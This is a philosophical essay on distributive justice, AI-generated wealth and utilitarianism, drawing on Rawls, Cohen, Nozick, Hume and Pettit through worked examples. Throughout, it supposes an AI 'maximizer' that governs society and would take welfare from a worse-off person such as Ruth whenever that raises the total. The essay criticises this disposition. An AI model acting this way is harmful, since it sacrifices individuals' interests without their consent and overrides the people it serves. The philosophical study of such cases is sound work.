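Rawls judges improvements from an imaginary starting point at which everyone has equal rights, income and wealth. *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* (Fisher and McClennen, 2011) quotes his claim that inequalities are acceptable if they "make everyone better off than in this hypothetical starting situation". People in our example are equal at present, so A seems to meet this condition. But Rawls adds that a theory of justice has to choose between countless ways of making everyone better off. He chooses the arrangement that does most for the worst off, which is B.

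Incomes today are very unequal, so the benchmark of equal division is more demanding for some people than others. Rawls applied it within one society. If we apply it to the world, dividing current output equally would give everyone about $15,000 a year. Someone who lives on $500 a year could see her income rise tenfold and still be $10,000 below the benchmark.

Brian Barry reconstructed Rawls's reasoning as an argument in two stages. Differences in talent are a matter of luck, so the starting point should be equal. But it would be irrational to insist on equality if an unequal arrangement made everyone better off. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1995) replied that the stages don't fit together. Suppose a third option gives Ruth and Omar 200 each. It is equal, and both gain. If luck could not justify inequality at the start, how can it justify leaving the equal option for A? As Bertram (2009),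 in *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)*, explains, Cohen's answer is that equality at the higher level is usually possible, and only seems impossible because talented people won't work as hard without higher pay. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), Cohen adds that the appeal to everyone's advantage introduces something other than justice. (He does accept extra pay for work that is unusually arduous.)

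Cohen's objection applies directly to the owners of AI. If they refuse to develop it unless they keep most of the gains, B may be unavailable, and Ruth is better off with A than with nothing. But the owners made B unavailable by their own decision, so they cannot use its absence to justify A. A maximizer that controls everything has even less of an excuse, since it could choose B but prefers A for the sake of 10 units.

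Barry had already replied that free choice of occupation is a basic liberty, so justice cannot require talented people to take a job at equal pay. That may protect a surgeon who would rather garden, but it is less clear that it protects someone's ownership of a data centre. Fisher and McClennen reply that equality at 200 is wasteful if Omar could have 210 without leaving Ruth with less. This is a good reason to prefer B to strict equality, but not to prefer A. Bertram raises a deeper doubt, from the philosopher Susan Hurley, about why an equal starting point should be any less arbitrary than an unequal one, since removing bad reasons for inequality doesn't by itself supply a good reason for equality.

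### Nozick on who gets the surplus

Nozick rejects equal division, but he also denies that people may do as they like to others as long as they pay for the damage. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he says that something fully compensates a person if it leaves her no worse off than she would otherwise have been. He sets aside whether to compare this with the position she was in or the one she was heading for. He then asks why we shouldn't let people cross another person's boundary, meaning do something that would violate her rights without her consent, if they fully compensate her.

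One of Nozick's answers is that full compensation gives the whole benefit of an exchange to the person who took without asking. Suppose Omar takes Ruth's land because he needs it to build his machine. Without AI she would have had 25, so if the total is 420, full compensation leaves her with 25 and him with 395. If he had needed her permission, she could have held out for much more. Nozick sees no reason why all exchanges should happen on one side's favourite terms. He calls the price the two would have agreed beforehand "market compensation". He also thinks nobody has an acceptable theory of the fair price, so he would not simply rely on a formula like Nash's equal split of the gains. The best way to find the price is to let people negotiate.

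Another answer is that people would live in fear. A man might think his neighbour lucky to get $2,000 for a broken arm. But if someone told him that they might break his arm next month and pay him the same, he would spend the month in dread. People who were never attacked would share that dread, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick admits that this does not apply to every loss, since few people would fear having a car taken if they knew they would be fully paid for it. He adds that letting people cross other people's boundaries and pay later uses people as means and upsets their plans, and that no payment can make up for some injuries.

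Patrick Shaw gives a case, which Fisher and McClennen discuss, where everyone gains but someone still seems to have been wronged. Angela is about to inherit a fortune from an uncle she despises, and would destroy it if she knew about it. Her lawyer secretly diverts the money to a cause that benefits everyone, including her, even though the inheritance is hers.

Much depends on whether anyone crossed a boundary in creating AI wealth. Nozick says making others worse off isn't enough to justify prohibiting an act. If a company builds a better translation system from materials it rightfully owns, he would say the translators it displaces have no claim to the profits. If it takes people's property or exposes them to serious danger, it may owe them compensation, sometimes more than the damage. He allows some crossings without consent when asking everyone first is impractical, as it would be for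 a risk to billions of people.

### Deals that help both sides

A person can gain from a voluntary deal and still have reason to complain about its terms. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called such deals mutually advantageous exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* gives the example of a shopkeeper who doubles the price of a snow shovel to $30 during a blizzard. A customer who needs the shovel badly is better off buying it than going without, but worse off than if the price had been fair. The updated entry (2001) describes a worker who could survive on $2 an hour and produces $10 worth of value. If the employer pays $3, cooperation creates a surplus of $8, of which the worker gets $1. Ruth's share under A is smaller still, since AI adds 400 to today's total and she gets 10 of it.

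Wertheimer held that a fair price is the one a competitive market would have produced, not necessarily one that divides the gains equally, as Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*. Critics find this standard conservative, and AI makes the problem clear. In Jackson and Kanik's wage model, competition lowers a translator's pay as AI gets cheaper. By Wertheimer's standard nobody exploits her, however much richer the economy has become.

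Exploitation also requires that the exploiter gain from the victim. The owners of machines don't exploit people they no longer need, just as an employer doesn't exploit someone by never hiring her. A maximizer that picks A gains nothing for itself, so it isn't exploiting Ruth either. She can still complain that her share is too small, but she has to appeal to a standard of fairness that doesn't depend on what she contributes.

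An objection to a deal's terms is not always a reason to stop the deal. Some philosophers accept the nonworseness claim, that a voluntary deal that benefits both sides cannot be morally worse than no deal. According to *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Wertheimer rejects it. But even someone who thinks A is unfair may want it to go ahead if the only alternative is (10, 10), and Ruth would presumably choose it.

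### When everyone has enough

Sufficientarians think it is a mistake to focus on shares. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter whether some had more. Roger Crisp (2003) made a similar case with an example set in Beverly Hills. If we can give fine wine either to the rich or to the super-rich, it seems absurd to favour the rich just because they are worse off. Crisp bases priority for the worse off on compassion, which he thinks no longer applies once people are doing well enough.

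This view is the most favourable to the abundance argument. If 15 is enough, Ruth has no serious complaint about getting 20, and choosing A for its larger total is acceptable. If enough is 50, she falls far short under A and is well above it under B. Frankfurt ties the threshold to a life a person can reasonably be content with. That threshold is hard to turn into a number, and it may rise as technology makes longer and healthier lives possible.

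Sufficiency doesn't support Relevance as it stands, though. If 15 is enough and Ruth has 200, pushing her down to 20 for someone else's benefit leaves her with enough. She has lost nine tenths of her welfare, but a strict sufficientarian would say she has no complaint of justice. The view replaces the present baseline with the threshold for having enough, which protects the poor much better than the comfortable. Paula Casal pointed out in 2007 that one can accept that it is especially important for everyone to have enough without accepting that nothing else about distribution matters.

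### Is a forgone gain a sacrifice?

Other defenders of the maximizer rely on the ordinary meaning of "sacrifice", which is to take something from someone or use her. Under A, nobody takes anything from Ruth. A donor who gives £100 to one charity has not sacrificed the people whom another charity would have helped. McKerlie notes that some versions of the separateness objection make this distinction, holding that one person's gain can outweigh another's forgone gain but not another's loss. He adds that an objection restricted to losses would not support everything egalitarians want.

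This is a fair point about Nozick's version of the objection, which concerns what people do to one another. It works less well against Rawls, who complained that utilitarians choose for a society as one person would choose for herself. A maximizer does this when it picks A over B. It accepts 180 less for Ruth because Omar gets 190 more, and her starting point of 10 doesn't affect the calculation. If they had started at 200 and 210, it would have made the same choice, and everyone would agree that it had sacrificed her.

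So Relevance holds for critics who object only to taking things from people, but not for those who object to settling conflicts between people by adding up welfare. The first group has to explain why the starting point matters so much, and the second has to accept that Omar has a complaint under B.

### What each baseline would cost

The amount of AI wealth needed to satisfy these critics varies enormously. Suppose world output grows a hundredfold in thirty years while the population stays the same, so that output per person rises from $15,000 to $1.5 million a year.

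| What people are owed | Share of future output needed |
|---|---|
| No less than their income today | 1% |
| No less than they would have had without AI, at 2% growth a year | 1.8% |
| Enough, at $40,000 each | 2.7% |
| An equal share | 100% |
| The best option available for each person | Impossible |

Five percent of output would cover the top three rows together, even for people who are rich today. That would satisfy someone who objects only to losses, and probably Frankfurt too. Nozick would first ask who owned the 5 percent. Rawls and Cohen would ask who got the other 95 percent, and whether the worst off could have had more of it.

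## Whether an objection lapses when its cases do not arise

Suppose the critics agree on a baseline, and a maximizer then governs for centuries without anyone falling below it. According to Relevance, the sacrifice objection would not apply to utilitarianism in that world. That is true if the objection is only about what happens to people. But many critics also object to what utilitarianism would allow in other circumstances, or to how it weighs people's interests even when nobody loses.

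### Three versions of the objection

Ball (1993), in *Maximin Justice, Sacrifice, and the Reciprocity Argument*, finds three versions of the objection in the debate that Rawls started:

- **Practical:** utilitarianism permits gross inequality, severe losses of liberty or even slavery.
- **Hypothetical:** it could permit these things in some possible world, so justice depends on how the facts turn out.
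- **Theoretical:** it treats individuals' interests in the wrong way, or has the wrong idea of a person, whatever its results.

To see how they come apart, compare a maximizer with a guardian, who also wants a large total but never lets anyone fall below 10 to get it. Ruth and Omar live under one or the other, in good years and bad:

| | Ruth | Omar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year, share equally | 100 | 100 | 200 |
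| Good year, favour Omar | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Bad year, change nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Bad year, favour Omar | 4 | 18 | 22 |

In good years both rulers share equally, so an observer could not tell them apart. In a bad year the guardian changes nothing, while the maximizer takes 6 from Ruth because Omar gains 8. If bad years never come, the practical version of the objection applies to no actual case. The hypothetical version still applies, because the maximizer would have taken the 6 in a bad year. The theoretical version applies even in good years, because the maximizer shares only because 200 is more than 180.

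Rawls relies mainly on the last two versions. He objects to a principle that "may require" worse prospects for some people so that others can have more. He mentions the claim that utilitarianism could justify slavery or serfdom, but adds that he doesn't need to settle whether it is true. So a forecast that such cases will never arise doesn't affect most of his argument. If the other premises of the abundance argument hold, AI wealth answers the practical version of the objection. To answer the other versions, defenders of the abundance argument have to show that an objection has force only if its cases actually occur.

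### Justice where there is plenty

The best support for that claim comes from David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagines that nature gives everyone whatever they could want, without their having to work for it. People would still be kind to one another, but no one would have thought of justice, by which he mainly means rules about property. If somebody took what I was holding, I could reach out and pick up something just as good. Hume makes the same point about particular goods in real life. Nobody owns the air, and where there is more fertile land than people can use, nobody owns that either. There may even be countries where people own water but not land, because water is scarce there.

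Hume concludes that extreme plenty makes justice useless and so suspends our obligation to follow its rules. A utilitarian could similarly argue that complaints about sacrifice are complaints of injustice, and so lapse when there is enough for everyone.

Rawls, building on Hume, describes the "circumstances of justice", the conditions under which people can cooperate and need rules for doing so. In these circumstances, resources are moderately scarce, no one is strong enough to dominate the rest, and people have different aims that lead them to make conflicting claims. Without them, he says, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nothing threatened life and limb.

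The comparison with courage supports the utilitarian less than it seems to. Someone who has never faced danger may still be a coward because of how she would behave if she did, so the absence of danger hides the fault without removing it. Hume's conclusion that justice disappears when it stops being useful is stronger, but it depends on his view that public usefulness is the only source of justice. Critics of utilitarianism reject that view, so they have no reason to accept his conclusion.

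Hume's plenty also goes far beyond what a basic income of $40,000 would provide. In it, everyone has whatever their "most voracious appetites" could want and can instantly replace anything they lose. Software and manufactured goods might meet that standard one day, but a garden by the sea or a seat in parliament would not, because someone who lost one could not instantly replace it. Hume's own reasoning about water and land implies that rules of justice would still apply to whatever stayed scarce.

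Even unlimited goods would not end every conflict. Rawls points out that people disagree about religion, philosophy and politics, and that the ideals of saints and heroes can conflict as much as any other interests. Suppose a very rich town could ban a minority's worship. 1,000 people would each gain 1 unit of welfare from the ban, and the ten worshippers would each lose 50. The ban adds 500 to the total, so a maximizer would impose it even if nobody were short of anything. Wealth could make the ban unnecessary, for example by letting the two groups live apart, but only if they were willing to.

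Hume and Rawls both assume limited generosity as well as scarcity. In another of Hume's imaginary worlds, goods are as scarce as they are now, but each person cares about everybody else's interests as much as their own. Justice would be useless there too. A maximizer has this kind of concern, so a utilitarian might say that rule by a maximizer would make justice unnecessary even if goods stayed scarce.

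But in Hume's world everyone is generous. Ruth would offer Omar the 6 units, and he would refuse any gift that hurt her more than it helped him. Hume describes each person there as "a second self" to the others, which is close to the fusion of persons that Rawls complains about. This fusion does no harm when the people who bear the losses also see others as second selves. If a maximizer ruled over people with ordinary motives, it would take the 6 units from Ruth even though she hadn't offered them.

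Hume's account has another consequence that defenders of the abundance argument should find unwelcome. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to resist. He says humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. If AI left most people with no leverage, they would be in much the same position. Hume adds that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to see the relationship this way and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Most critics of utilitarianism would say that people who cannot resist need justice most.

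### Protection that depends on wealth

Pettit's work on what he calls robust goods gives a reason to care about bad years that may never come. Such goods require that people would also treat you well in some circumstances that don't arise. As he explains in *Restating the claims*, a reply to critics of his book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a friend who helps you today gives you a benefit, but she gives you friendship only if she would also have helped in a range of other circumstances. Respect likewise requires that other people leave you free to make certain choices, and would still have done so if you had chosen differently or they had been in a worse mood.

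A disposition can also persist when there is no occasion to act on it. Pettit says that a gold-digger is still disposed to sponge on you after you lose your money. Similarly, a maximizer in a rich world is still disposed to take from Ruth whenever that would raise the total. Even in good years, when she gets the benefit that respect would have brought her, the maximizer does not respect her.

How much that matters may depend on more than how likely a bad year is. If the chance is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one bad year is 33 percent over forty years and 63 percent over a century. Pettit thinks probability is the right measure when the danger comes from nature, which is why we are content with a vaccine that makes illness unlikely. When the danger depends on another person's will, we also want security, and we are glad of the law's protection even when everyone around us means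 well. A shortage may come from nature, but the maximizer decides how to respond to it.

A utilitarian could answer that Pettit is worried about weakness, whim, hostility and the desire for power, none of which a maximizer has. It follows one rule, and Ruth could in principle work out when that rule would make her worse off. But in practice, she would need all the information it has about everyone's welfare. One newly discovered, very efficient claimant could turn a good year into a bad one for her, even without a shortage.

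Pettit's view still allows some sacrifices. Respect has to hold up only where nothing overrides the reasons for it, and a terrible emergency might override them. Pettit is also a consequentialist, so he judges acts by how much good they bring about, and he thinks we should promote robust goods as much as we can. Robustness therefore counts against a maximizer that cares only about welfare. A maximizer that also valued secure respect would have a reason to leave Ruth alone in a bad year, but it might still deny her respect to secure it for ten others.

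The hypothetical version of the objection matters in practice if someone builds a maximizer. Its developers would have to choose its values before anyone knew how much wealth there would be, and those values would still guide its decisions during a war or the collapse of a power grid. If it had governed only in good years, no one could tell from its record whether it was a maximizer or a guardian.

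### Whether basic principles depend on facts

In a 2003 article, and again in *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, G. A. Cohen argued that our most basic principles don't rest on facts. As Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, summarizes the claim, some of them must hold however the world happens to be. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out the argument in three steps:

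1. If a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation involves a more basic principle, which we would still accept if the fact were false.
3. This cannot go on for ever, so anyone who is clear about what they believe and why will eventually reach principles that no fact supports.

Someone might say that we may let a maximizer govern because AI wealth means that nobody will lose. The natural explanation of why this fact would count in the maximizer's favour is that it is wrong to make some people lose for others' benefit. But that principle belongs to the critics, and utilitarianism conflicts with it. A utilitarian can avoid this difficulty by saying that she is only answering critics on their own terms. She then shows that her theory and theirs recommend the same acts in a rich world, but leaves open which theory is right.

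Rawls uses similar reasoning when he decides which conceptions of justice to compare. He excludes proposals that assign a different principle to each set of circumstances, because we would naturally ask what underlying principle determines the assignment. One such proposal would be to maximize welfare when there is plenty and protect each person when there is not. If its purpose is to raise total welfare, the protection should stop whenever it lowers the total. But if its purpose is to prevent sacrifice, the ban on sacrifice is the underlying principle, and maximizing welfare is only a policy for times of plenty.

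Rawls, unlike Cohen, thinks first principles may properly depend on general truths about economics and psychology. Asking for principles that hold in all possible worlds raises what he calls the "ethics of creation", the question a god would face in choosing which world to make. He doubts that human beings can answer it.

Rawls needs such facts himself. His difference principle favours the arrangement that does most for the worst off, which seems to give absurd results in cases like this one:

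| | Worse-off person gains | Better-off person gains |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Second option | 0.000001 | 1 |

The difference principle picks the second option, giving up almost a million units for the sake of a millionth. Rawls replies that real societies do not offer such choices, partly because equal liberty and fair opportunity keep the gaps between people from growing so large. Kurtulmus (2009), in *Rawls and Cohen on Facts and Principles*, argues that facts play a similar role in Rawls's theory and in some defences of utilitarianism. If Rawls may set aside cases that will not arise, it seems a utilitarian may do so too.

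R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism in this way in a 1976 essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He thought diminishing returns, and the envy and hatred that inequality breeds, gave utilitarians good reason to favour a fairly equal distribution. Critics could invent fantastic cases in which utilitarians would still have to favour extreme inequality, but he called this "an illegitimate form of argument". In a 1979 article he imagined an island where well-run slavery left people better off than freedom did on the island next door. He accepted that utilitarianism might then favour keeping slavery, but argued that real slave-owners never behave so well and that our principles should suit the actual world.

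An engineer can reasonably ignore the complaint that her bridge would collapse if gravity were three times as strong, but she cannot ignore floods. A failure of abundance is more like a flood, because nearly everyone has always lived in moderate scarcity. Our moral judgments also developed under those conditions. If remote cases are bad evidence, Hare should worry more about a world with a thousand times our wealth than about a bad harvest. The same growth could also give societies a wider range of choices, and so weaken Rawls's assurance that they will never have to choose between sparing the poor a tiny loss and giving others an enormous gain.

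Miriam Ronzoni and Laura Valentini object in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism* (2008) that Cohen's argument concerns how principles depend on one another, whereas theories like Rawls's are about how to justify them. Mandle makes the related point that our firmest moral judgments concern people like us in conditions like ours. He finds it bewildering to ask, as Cohen does, what principles would suit beings who live for only 24 hours. Tom Hurka replied to Mandle that explaining a truth differs from finding evidence for it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but we discovered the law of gravity by watching things fall. Judgments about ordinary cases can similarly be our evidence for a principle that holds everywhere.

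If Hurka is right, a utilitarian may doubt our intuitions about strange cases without denying that her principle applies to them. She can say that we don't know what to think about the well-run slave island, but she can't dismiss it as irrelevant because nobody will ever live there.

A defender of Relevance might write the condition into the principle, as in "When resources are scarce, do not sacrifice anyone." The philosopher Thomas Pogge distinguishes between principles that mention facts in their content and principles that apply only if certain facts hold. The principle about scarce resources mentions a condition, but one can accept it in a rich world as well as in a poor one, and a maximizer rejects it in both.

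Rawls gives two reasons for building protections into first principles rather than leaving them to facts. The first is that the utilitarian's assumptions may be uncertain or false, and people would rather secure their liberties directly than have them depend on speculative calculations. That worry applies to each factual premise of the abundance argument. The second reason would hold even if the calculations always favoured equal liberty. By adopting principles that guarantee it, people publicly tell one another that they do not wish the facts had been different. A maximizer could not honestly say this to Ruth, because if taking her 6 units would have produced a larger total, it would have preferred a world in which it could take them.

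### What separateness might mean

According to the theoretical version of the objection, utilitarianism treats people wrongly even when its verdicts do no harm. In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner discuss three interpretations of this claim, and abundance affects each differently.

On one reading, the objection is that the person who bears a loss gets nothing in return. If AI wealth left each person better off by the chosen baseline, that would meet the objection without further philosophical argument. But Chappell and Meissner think utilitarians can answer it in a poor world too. Besides denying that Ruth has a veto, they suggest an argument from a veil of ignorance. If she didn't know who she would be, and had an equal chance of being anyone, the policy with the highest average welfare would give her the best prospects, so she should agree to it in advance.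 Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would reply that good prospects do not settle what we owe to the person who ends up losing.

On another reading, the objection is that utilitarianism treats people as fungible, meaning that one can replace another without loss. Peter Singer compared beings on this view to receptacles, where it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents go into another without spilling. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* uses the example of Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people. Since total well-being will be the same whichever she saves, she feels indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 note and two tens. Something seems badly wrong with her attitude. With abundance, she could have enough antivenom for both and never have to choose, but she would still see them as interchangeable.

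Chappell's solution is to change what the utilitarian values. On a crude view, only total welfare matters in itself, and people matter only as containers for it. Chappell instead holds that each person's welfare matters separately. Connie should then feel torn between two equally strong concerns, as an art lover would if she could save only a painting or an equally great sculpture. Someone choosing which foot to have massaged would not be torn, because either choice would serve the same desire for pleasure. Chappell also holds that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it. If a utilitarian of this kind came to believe that some pain was good for Bob in itself, she would no longer have the same reason to relieve it, whereas someone who only wanted less pain in the world would still want to relieve it.

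This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians cannot value individuals, and it works at any level of wealth. But it changes only how the maximizer feels about Ruth's loss, not whether the maximizer imposes it. Chappell considers the objection trivial if it simply assumes a right not to be sacrificed, since utilitarians obviously deny that right. Many critics base their case on that right, however, so the maximizer's regret would not lead them to withdraw the objection.

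Chappell does propose one change that could affect verdicts. Death may be bad for a person beyond the loss of future happiness, because it cuts short her plans and projects. A maximizer that counted this harm would not kill Ruth to make room for a slightly happier replacement. But the protection depends on how large the harm is. In the earlier case, where sparing each person meant forgoing 94 units of welfare, the harm of interrupted plans would have to exceed 94 units to protect any of them.

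On the remaining reading, the mistake is to add up benefits to different people at all. In T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room, and sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most of us think that Jones comes first however many are watching. A richer station could avoid the conflict because it could afford a second transmitter. But growth can also make such conflicts harder to avoid, by increasing the number of viewers. If Jones would lose 1,000 units of welfare and each viewer a hundredth of a unit, 100,000 viewers would balance his loss. In a civilization of trillions of digital minds, a far smaller pleasure for each could outweigh Jones's pain.

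Chappell and Meissner answer with arguments from Derek Parfit, who thought we might favour Jones because he is worse off and still add up benefits across people. We would surely give five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer rather than fifty more years to one adult. Parfit also argued against the idea that a year of life for one person outweighs a minute for any number of others. Suppose that a community of 1,051,201 people must choose, once for each member, between a year for that person and a minute for everyone else. Each person gains one year if they always choose the year, but 1,051,200 minutes, or two years, if they always choose the minute.

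A critic could say that the year is still the better option when the choice comes up only once. Parfit replied that a rule that holds only in some contexts is a rule of thumb, not a fundamental principle. Utilitarians who accept this reply can hardly defend their own principle as harmless in a rich world, since that defence also depends on context.

Alastair Norcross, in *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2008), argues that talk of separateness adds nothing to older disputes. The objection could mean that we cannot add up gains and losses across people to judge which outcome is better. Norcross finds this untenable. John Taurek, who argued for something close to it, had to say that we have no moral reason to prefer one death to five, or even to five million. The objection could instead mean that it is sometimes wrong to bring about the better outcome. According to Norcross, this relies on distinctions,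 such as the one between killing and letting die, whose importance nearly all consequentialists deny.

Norcross refers to two cases from Philippa Foot. In one, we can save either five people from drowning or one person elsewhere. In the other, we can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people would save the five in the first case and refuse to drive on in the second, although the numbers are the same. So they are willing to count lives, but they object to killing one person to save the others. If consequentialists are right that the difference between killing someone and failing to save them doesn't matter in itself, they can defend driving on without appealing to abundance. If they are wrong, a second road to the five would spare the driver the choice, but it would not show that driving over someone is permissible when there is only one road.
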